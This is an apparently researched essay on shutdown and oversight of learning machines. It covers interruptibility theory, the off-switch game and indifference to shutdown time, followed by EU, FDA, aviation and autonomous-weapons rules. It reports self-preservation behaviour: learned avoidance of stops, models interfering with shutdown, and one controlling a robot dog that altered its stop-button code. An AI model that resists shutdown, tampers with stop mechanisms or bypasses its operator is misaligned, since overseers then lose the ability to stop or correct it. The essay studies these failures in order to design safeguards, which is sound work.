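Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going to the door and the Sarsa robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong's correction is small. When a worker interrupts the robot, Sarsa updates its table with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, in place of the one the worker forced on it. (The table ignores the random actions that both methods take now and then in order to explore.)

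The result depends on accurate records. Suppose the worker cuts the power after the robot has picked up a box, and the software records "fetched a box, earned 0". The value of fetching then falls to 0.5 and the value of driving to the door falls to 0.45, so Q-learning avoids the door as well.

### What the proof requires

The proof for these two methods assumes bounded rewards and a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The learning rate must fall over time, but not too fast. The robot must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, while the share of its choices made at random gradually falls toward zero.

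That last condition conflicts with a stop that always works. If the worker stops the robot at the door every time, it never learns the value of fetching a box. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some stop commands while it learns. The probability that a command takes effect approaches 1 over time. One of their schedules sets this probability at 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps. With *c* = 1, the robot still ignores about 7% of commands after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the stop more reliable but lets the robot explore less.

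This is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable near people. In a burning plant, the stop has to work every time, and the engineers have to accept that the robot may therefore never learn what is behind some doors.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the robot's behaviour directly without a table of values, can easily be made safe in the same way. They also do not address stops that the robot knows about in advance, such as one at 2 am every night. The robot should prepare for these stops, for example by putting down a drum of solvent beforehand.

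A more basic limitation is that they assume the reward is already right. If the worker stops the robot because of the rain, it makes sense for the robot to learn nothing from the interruption. But if she stops it because forklifts cross in front of the door and the engineers left forklifts out of the reward, a safely interruptible robot will keep driving into their path and depend on her to stop it each time. The engineers should then change the reward or bar the robot from the lane.

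### When a stop carries information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes the opposite approach and has the machine treat being stopped as evidence about what people want. The machine is meant to benefit a human as much as possible, but it does not know exactly what benefits her. It can act immediately without asking her, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off, or switch itself off.

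Suppose a robot at the chemical plant could close a valve. Closing it is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0.

- If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it defers to a human who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth

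0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This exceeds 2 only when *e* is below 0.4, so in this example the robot gains by deferring only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. This is the earlier rule for when a robot should ask for help, with no penalty for delay.

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, because it expects 10 either way. If the human wrongly blocks the action one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes refuse to defer, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

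*The Off-Switch Game* does not recommend making machines as unsure as possible, because an underconfident machine is ineffective, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

The game is useful for explaining why overconfidence is dangerous, but it is a poor basis for an emergency stop. Suppose the robot estimates from past records that a tired operator gets 45% of such decisions wrong. Deferring to her is worth 1.5 and acting is worth 2, so the robot would bypass her, even if that estimate were wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human is the machine's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might gain by disabling the switch, gathering more data and then deciding for itself.

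Neth (2025) adds two objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The first is that the argument assumes the machine always expects to gain from learning, which need not be true if, for instance, its designers make it give extra weight to the worst case. The second is that the machine may misread the human's answer. In one of Neth's examples, a digital assistant expects a hotel booking to be worth 40 if it books at once and 40.5 if it asks first. Because the gain is so small, asking becomes the worse choice if the assistant has little more than a 1% chance of confusing yes and no. A radio link into a burning building could easily have a higher error rate.

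### Machines indifferent to when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a safeguard meant to work even if designers fail to give a machine the right goals. They would train the machine to have preferences only between runs of the same length. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so a machine prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. The machine should always pick the best of the runs that end at noon, but it should choose at random between a run that ends at noon and one that ends in the evening, however much more it could do by evening.

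Thornley argues that, with some further conditions, such a machine will not pay to influence when people shut it down. Consider an inspection robot that can check more valves the longer it runs:

| Choice | Chance of a stop at noon | Valves checked by noon | Valves checked by evening | Expected valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the stop alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Spend time delaying the stop | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

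An ordinary maximiser delays the stop, because delaying gives an average of 5.5 valves against 5.1. Thornley's machine compares the choices separately for each stopping time. Delaying is worse whether the stop comes at noon (1 valve against 3) or in the evening (7 against 9), so the machine does not delay the stop.

The numbers come from a test question in *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on the proposal. The training method reduces the reward each time the machine repeats a running time, so the machine does better by varying its choice. In small simulated mazes, machines trained this way chose fairly randomly between short and long runs. They also collected about 74% of what was available in the time they had chosen, compared with 64 to 67% for conventionally trained ones. In four language models, the method reduced the share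 of answers that accepted a loss to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with conventional training, which is a real effect but too small to rely on beside a reactor.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method makes machines less useful. Even when a machine could collect far more by running longer, Thornley's version still chooses the short run about half the time. The score in the maze experiments doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares what each machine collected only with what was possible in the time it chose. For a robot in a hazardous place the loss seems tolerable, since people should decide how long it runs anyway.

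Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theory suggests, because a request to stop is evidence that carrying on may do harm. A machine that gives weight to human wishes will then comply, even if it would otherwise have kept going. This reasoning is much the same as in the off-switch game, and Neth's objections apply to it too.

Of the weaknesses Thornley acknowledges, recklessness is the most worrying for hazardous work. Suppose a machine can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Theft makes a shutdown 99% likely, so honest work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3. Thornley's machine steals anyway, because stealing yields $2 instead of $1 if the shutdown comes early and $102 instead of $101 if it comes late. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it. That is a fair answer for small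 thefts, but a robot that opens the wrong valve may do its damage before anyone can retrain it.

Thornley has a better answer to another worry, that a robot that doesn't care when it stops might have no reason to avoid being run over. Only the stop signal counts as a shutdown, so a robot lying broken in the road is still "running" but achieving nothing. Waiting for the traffic to clear is therefore the better choice.

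The machine may also block its own off switch by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a factory on top of the button because the site is convenient. A robot in an industrial plant could block its button with a pallet. Thornley proposes providing several ways to stop the machine, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

### Why the stop belongs in hardware

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) and *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that most language models usually obey a clear instruction to shut down, but that some carry on or interfere with the shutdown despite the instruction.

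These findings reveal little about a controller that learned only to walk or steer. It reads no instructions and, like the warehouse robot, might learn to avoid stops through its rewards. The findings matter more where a language model directs a robot and can change its software. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a model that controlled a robot dog and sometimes prevented its own shutdown, for example by altering the code behind the stop button. It did so in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. When Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, by contrast, engineers checked the plan and sent the commands themselves.

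Thorstad notes that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in some models, so part of it may be misunderstanding. The cause matters to whoever trains the model, but a machine that fails to stop is just as dangerous to a technician next to it whatever the cause.

Robots have one advantage over other AI systems, which is that a single switch can cut the power to their motors. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. A switch between a robot's battery and its motors works wherever the software is running and whatever it has learned, even if the software has crashed. None of the methods above can guarantee this, because each depends on the training having worked or on the machine's estimates being right.

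Where cutting the power is dangerous, as with a walking robot, a separate controller should carry out the stop. The learning system should not be able to change that controller or delay its signal.

A robot can learn to avoid even a hardware stop, because cutting the power reduces its reward. The software therefore has to record the stop as an action that someone imposed. Engineers can check for avoidance by comparing how often the robot goes near the door before and after a week with many stops. If the visits drop and nobody has changed the task, the robot has probably learned from the stops, and engineers should find out why before they let it operate out of sight.

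## Who may change a system that keeps learning

After a robot learns to avoid a door, its operator still has all her powers over it, including the power to stop it with a button, but her knowledge of how it behaves is out of date. Someone therefore also needs change authority, the right to decide whether a learned change takes effect.

### When every button works

Suppose engineers test a plant-inspection robot in 3,000 runs and see no dangerous failures. By a statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, as long as the tests resemble real use. But this applies only to the model they tested. If the robot makes 200 runs a day and changes its model every night, each version makes only 200 runs. After a day with no dangerous failures, the engineers can be 95% confident only that the day's version fails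 in less than 1.5% of runs. If they assume that each new version behaves much like the previous one, the older runs still provide some evidence about its safety, but the engineers do not know how much.

The operator has a similar problem. After months with the robot, she knows that it slows down in steam, so she no longer steps back when it approaches through steam. If it learns overnight to keep its speed, she is in danger because she still expects it to slow down.

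Beyerer says that even experienced operators struggle to judge what learning has changed, and he explains part of the reason in his interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme. People can basically control what a machine learns when they select and prepare its training data. But nobody prepares the data that a machine collects alone during months under water or in space, so nobody can predict in which direction or how far its behaviour will change. The power to intervene at any time is then less useful, because a person who does not know what the machine has learned cannot easily tell when to intervene.

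### From frozen models to free learning

Engineers can allow a machine more or less freedom to change. The four arrangements below run from the strictest to the loosest.

| Arrangement | Who holds change authority | How to reverse a change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The manufacturer, who can only issue a new version | Nothing changes in use |
| Approved updates: engineers retrain a copy offline | A named person who approves each version | Reinstall the previous version |
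| Pre-agreed changes: an update takes effect if it passes set tests | Whoever approved the limits and the tests | Software restores the last version that passed |
| Free learning inside a fixed safety envelope | People for the envelope, in effect nobody for changes inside it | Load a saved copy or switch to a backup controller |

Even a frozen model needs new tests once parts have worn out or somebody has rebuilt the hall it works in.

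Requiring approval for each update gives a person a real decision if she has time to make it. If a new version arrives every week with a 200-page test report, she may end up approving it as automatically as the operator who answers an alert every few seconds. Going back to the old version is not always safe. If technicians have fitted new brakes since the update, the old model may still drive the robot as if it had the old ones, so engineers should test it on the current hardware before relying on it as a fallback.

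When changes are agreed in advance, their limits should be measured against the version that people originally approved. Suppose a robot detects 99% of the people in its path, and each update may lower that figure by at most half a percentage point compared with the previous version. After ten updates, the robot could detect only 94% and miss six people in a hundred instead of one, even though every update stayed within the limit.

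Under free learning, run-time assurance can still stop the machine before it leaves its limits, but those limits cover only the hazards someone anticipated. A robot could obey every speed and distance limit and still learn to skip the gas measurement in the far corner because the trip takes too long. This would also be hard to reverse, because the behaviour changed a little every hour and engineers may not know which saved copy predates the problem.

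### A data centre and a distillation column

Google's learned model for data-centre cooling at first only advised the operators. In 2016 Google reported that the model had cut the energy needed for cooling by up to 40%. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so Google gave the system direct control of the cooling, a change it announced in 2018.

Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It discards settings that would break a safety limit and those whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence. A local control system then checks the chosen settings again before applying them. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and the plant goes back to its ordinary rules.

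Savings rose from about 12% at the start to about 30% nine months later, which Google attributed to more data, so the system did learn while it was in control. But Google did not say who approved each retrained version, so its announcement does not show who held change authority or whether anyone could have refused an update. In 2022 researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported live trials of a similar controller at two commercial sites, with savings of about 9% and 13%. Former members of the cooling team founded a company, Phaidra, to sell this kind of control to data centres and factories.

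The second case is closer to the hazards of the burning plant. In January and February 2022, a controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. Conventional controllers had not worked on the column, and operators had been setting its valves by hand. Yokogawa had trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a simulator before using it at the plant.

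ENEOS Materials, the plant's new owner, adopted the system for regular use in March 2023, after it had operated for about a year. The companies reported that the plant used about 40% less steam than under manual control. They also reported that the same control model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, which suggests that it did not learn while it controlled the plant. Yokogawa has since taken the technique to a gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

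Neither case supports letting a controller change itself unsupervised near hazardous chemicals. JSR's column shows that a model trained beforehand can do a difficult job for a long time. Google's cooling system is better evidence that retraining helps, but most mistakes there waste electricity or overheat servers.

### What Europe will require from January 2027

On 20 January 2027 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) pointed out two concerns that bear on who may change a machine: software updates can alter its behaviour after sale, and manufacturers may be unable to assess the risks of machine learning fully before sale.

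The regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. Their manufacturers must ensure that:

- the control system does not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space;
- software-based safety systems can record data on their safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year;
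- it is possible "at all times" to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

No machine or operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. Together, these rules come close to letting a machine learn within fixed limits set by the manufacturer, as long as no change makes it dangerous.

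The meaning of "correct" is less clear. It could mean stopping the machine, overriding it or reinstalling an earlier version, but nobody can do any of these to a robot that has lost its radio link in a burning building. The regulation deals with that case separately, by requiring that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. A sensible reading is that the robot must be safe on its own whenever nobody can correct it.

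The records will do little for the operator, because manufacturers have to make them available only when a national authority makes a reasoned request for evidence that the machine complies. Two other provisions help her more. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety-relevant software it is running, and a self-evolving machine must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions in a way she can understand. She can therefore find out that the version number has changed and what the robot is about to do, but not that it no longer slows down in steam.

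The regulation does not cover weapons, seagoing vessels, most road vehicles and aircraft, or machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. It covers the ground robot at the chemical plant if that robot is an ordinary civilian product, but it may not cover the undersea robot. Machines that reach the EU market before 20 January 2027 fall under the old directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

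### Who has to inspect the learning part

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that need independent assessment, and two of them involve learning. One is a separately sold safety component with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The other is a machine with such a system built in.

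According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the independent body examines only the built-in learning system, not the whole machine. The assessment is compulsory only if the learning system performs a safety function. For example, if a learned camera model decides when the inspection robot brakes for people, and that model counts as self-evolving, an independent body has to assess it. If the learned model only chooses the route, and a conventional laser scanner triggers the brakes, this rule does not apply.

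This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid using learning in the parts that protect people, which is probably good. But a robot can also do harm through the route it takes, for instance by blocking a staircase during an evacuation, and no outsider has to examine how it learned to choose routes.

### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The regulation leaves "self-evolving behaviour" undefined. It could mean only machines that learn in operation, or any machine whose behaviour came from training.

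Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues for the wider meaning. A frozen neural network acquired its behaviour by adapting to data, and it can still respond unpredictably to something new even though its parameters no longer change. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it stands to gain if more products need them, but the argument has some support in the Commission's 2021 proposal. A learned model is hard to assess before sale even if it never changes again.

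The wording alone seems to support the narrow reading, which excludes frozen models. Something that stays the same is not evolving in the ordinary sense of the word, and the duty to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" during the machine's life makes little sense for a frozen model. But most deployed models are frozen, so the narrow reading would exempt nearly all of them from independent assessment, and a court might hesitate to interpret the rule so that it applies to so few.

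In September 2025, four European manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to postpone the independent assessment of learning systems until at least 24 months after official guidance had clarified the term (*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*, 2025). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the unions argued that such machines count as high-risk for good reason and that a delay would add to the uncertainty. The associations dropped the request about AI from a revised paper in early 2026 without saying why.

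The guidance on AI in safety functions is late. The Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the drafting group had not yet agreed on this one, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) record that binding interpretation is a matter for the Court of Justice, so the guidance will not bind anyone even when it appears.

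Technical standards cannot decide the question either. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for standards on self-evolving machines, but forbade the standards bodies to define legal terms that the regulation leaves undefined. No such standards on AI were available under the regulation by August 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A manufacturer with a frozen safety model must therefore either pay for an assessment it may not need or sell a product that a court may later rule should have been assessed.

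### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law in force since 27 July 2026, changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act but kept both the undefined term and the January date. Before this law, a high-risk AI system in a machine would have had to satisfy both the Regulation and the Act. Now the Commission has to write the AI Act's requirements into the Machinery Regulation, in rules that apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body for workplace safety and standards, describes this amendment as late and long contentious. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital-rights groups, counts it among the deal's weaknesses.

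*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces a list of what the Commission must carry over, including the technical requirements for high-risk systems, quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring after sale matters most for a machine that changes, because it lets the manufacturer notice a bad change that no test before sale could have revealed. For about a year and a half, however, the Machinery Regulation's own rules will apply to self-evolving machines without these additions.

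The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely to optimise performance does not qualify. A controller that adjusts a distillation column to save steam could therefore fall outside this category, even though a wrong valve setting might be dangerous. The plant would then depend on its conventional safety systems, as engineers should design it to do in any case.

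### Changes that the authorities approve beforehand

Two provisions of the AI Act deal directly with high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Article 15(4) concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from next. Suppose a model sends inspectors to the pipes where it predicts leaks. They find leaks only there, the new data confirm the model's predictions, and it never learns about a corroded pipe elsewhere in the plant. Developers have to eliminate such loops or reduce the risk as far as possible. Here, they could send some inspectors to randomly chosen pipes.

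Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification generally requires a new assessment. But if the provider determined a change in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment, the change does not count as substantial, even if the system makes it by learning. The law thus allows pre-agreed changes, but relies heavily on the first assessment to examine them. A description such as "the system will improve its recognition of obstacles" is too vague to check. These rules will apply to AI systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

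Article 43 is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must copy into the Machinery Regulation. The regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards that affect the safety controls or extra measures for stability or strength. If a robot unexpectedly learns to pass closer to people, the remedy may be to retrain it without adding a guard. The change would then fail the last condition and not be a substantial modification, although the ban on hazardous changes to settings and rules might still apply.

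The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out in more detail what an advance approval should contain. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for devices with AI. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make these changes without a new application, but it will generally need one if it departs from the plan.

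For example, the maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to still find at least 90% (an invented figure) of the strokes in a fixed set of scans never used for training. The guidance allows for both automatic updates and those that staff install. It also recommends telling users about updates, which does more to correct the operator's outdated understanding of the system than a log that only the authorities can request.

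A device with an approved plan may still not learn while treating patients. AI devices on the US market were still locked when the FDA finalised its guidance, so there is little experience of plans that let software update itself. A fire brigade could use the same method for its robots, but burning buildings all differ, so a fixed test would be harder to assemble than one a hospital builds from thousands of scans.

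### Why aircraft models stay frozen

European aviation has so far kept to the strict end of the range. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained beforehand and excludes learning in operation. A manufacturer can retrain a model, but the new version is a change to an approved design and also needs approval. The US aviation authority's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The authority plans to deal with the fixed kind first.

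The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it makes further kinds of aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 15(4) on feedback loops, so the Commission will have to consider systems that keep learning, but it does not have to permit them in aircraft.

The caution suits aviation, where one version of a model may run in hundreds of aircraft and a bad update could endanger all of them at once. But it also delays fixes. If a frozen model makes errors on a certain kind of runway, every aircraft that carries it has the same flaw until the manufacturer retrains the model and the authority approves the result. In the meantime, airlines can ground the aircraft, avoid those runways or tell pilots to switch the function off, though this last option works only if the pilots know the function exists.

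## Decisions the law reserves for humans

An airline can tell its pilots to switch off a faulty function only if the rules leave that choice to pilots. Other laws and official policies reserve different decisions for people while a machine is working, such as whether to attack, launch a nuclear weapon, or stop the software that controls a gas network. To judge such a rule, we need to know which decision it reserves, who makes it, and what would break the rule. In hazardous work, it also matters whether anyone has to show that the person can use that authority in time.

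### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2017. On 4 September 2026 it agreed on "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning provisions that a future agreement could contain.

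In November the treaty's review conference met in Geneva to decide what to do with them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last days. At first a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the negotiators were discussing a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

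Jurist reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft the text. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. For now, no provision of the CCW deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a state that uses one is bound only by the law that covers all weapons.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The mandate leaves a protocol possible, but Løvold's forecast seems sound, because the governments that blocked a word in 2026 can block a protocol in the same way in 2028.

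### What the governments and campaigners want

According to Jurist, the United States favoured non-binding norms at the conference. It has long preferred the term "human judgement" to "human control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it argued that what matters is human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon.

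At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for "any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but said the forms of that control "should be left up to states to decide". If each state decides for itself what control requires, it is hard to see how any state could be found to fall short.

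Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding protocol. According to Jurist, they argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. At the September meeting, Austria said that humans "must always remain in control" and asked for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". It also warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the open issues. China asked only for a mandate that all sides could accept.

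The number of states that support a binding instrument on autonomous weapons depends on how they are counted. The campaign Stop Killer Robots used the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the treaty. Those 70 are about 55% of the members, which would be enough in a vote but not under a consensus rule.

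The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two rules that the experts' text lacks, according to its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful killings, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces might use such weapons and that armed groups might acquire or misuse them.

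The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again when the weapon strikes. A tank does not change in this way, so a person's decision to attack it is less likely to be out of date an hour later.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots told the experts that meaningful accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control". After the conference, the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies are already deploying the technology and that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

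### Which weapons the text covers

The September text applies to any combination of weapons and technical components that, without intervention by a human operator, is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life. The test is what the system can do, so a gun that can choose its own targets falls under the text even if its crew always chooses them.

Before the group adopted the text, the chair explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition covers a weapon if people give it a category of target and leave it to pick objects within that category. The case is different if the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation. Wood's anti-tank weapon, which hunts for tanks in a chosen area, would therefore count as autonomous, but a missile that a crew fires at a column it has already found apparently would not.

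*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, points out a difficulty with the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same. But in a modern network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly which components make up the weapon.

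This matters for human authority as well as for legal classification. If the weapon consists of whatever happened to be connected at the time, several people may each have operated part of it without anyone being in charge of the attack.

### Human control, or just control

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), reserved the central decision for humans: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. In the September text, the phrase became "control and human judgment".

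Governments argued at length about this seemingly trivial change. In the new word order, "human" modifies only "judgment", so a reader can take "control" to include automatic controls. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows why some delegations wanted this. Israel objected that the old phrase suggested continuous human control over the weapon, although people can also exercise judgment through its design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may need. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

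One proposed addition would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore noted that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in air defence against threats that arrive within seconds. In the terms used earlier, the time margin is negative. Singapore is right that such a rule would forbid these defences or force armies to pretend that somebody controls them.

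The new wording can also be too permissive. A government could claim to have met the requirement by citing a geographical limit in the software as its "control" and a lawyer's opinion from the previous year as its "human judgment". Bangladesh warned of this danger, saying that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural".

The Red Cross committee offered a better reading of the requirement. According to the same United Nations transcript, it said that the law of war requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander can therefore make the decision before launch, as Wood proposes, but it must be about a specific attack, in a specific place and on a specific day.

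The decision whether an attack's expected effects are lawful would then be reserved for the people who plan, order or carry out the attack. Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its understanding that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

### Whether a lack of control would be a breach

The GGE on LAWS draft listed measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

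- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning";
- make sure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner", and/or give it a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
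- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

"Should" is weaker than the wording of the same draft's prohibitions, such as the one on using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January that the draft told states to ensure control without making clear that a weapon lacking it would be illegal. Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, whatever term the experts used for that control.

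States still disagreed about the measures in the final week. The Red Cross committee said all of them are necessary, even if the details vary from weapon to weapon. Canada did not think states were obliged to take all of them. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned essential safeguards into options. If Canada is right, an army that sets no limit on the number of attacks has not breached its obligations, provided it has taken some other measure.

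The measure on machine learning is the most relevant to learning systems, but the word "significantly" weakens it. Small changes can add up, as they did for the robot whose detection rate fell slightly with each update, and the draft does not specify whether to compare a change with the previous settings or with those the commander approved. Some such limit seems to have remained in September, because Turkey recorded that the paragraph on mission parameters still allows autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised.

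The measure on deactivation has a similar gap. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer may satisfy it even if no human can stop the weapon after launch. That may be acceptable for a missile that flies for two minutes, but much less so for a drone that circles over a town for six hours.

The September text is weaker than the earlier drafts. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the legal standard from all international law to the law of war alone, though the chair describes it slightly more broadly as "international law applicable in armed conflict". One earlier draft had already dropped the predictability requirement, which reappeared in the ICRC's copy of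 the next draft.

Its loss matters more for weapons that learn than for others. Hua would give up human control in some cases but wanted predictability in its place. The September text does not explicitly require predictability or clearly ban weapons that lack human control. It still restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and those restrictions would probably be the easiest provisions to enforce if the text became binding.

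### The Pentagon's directive

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The omission is deliberate, as American officials regard "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations.

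The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must then approve the weapon before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

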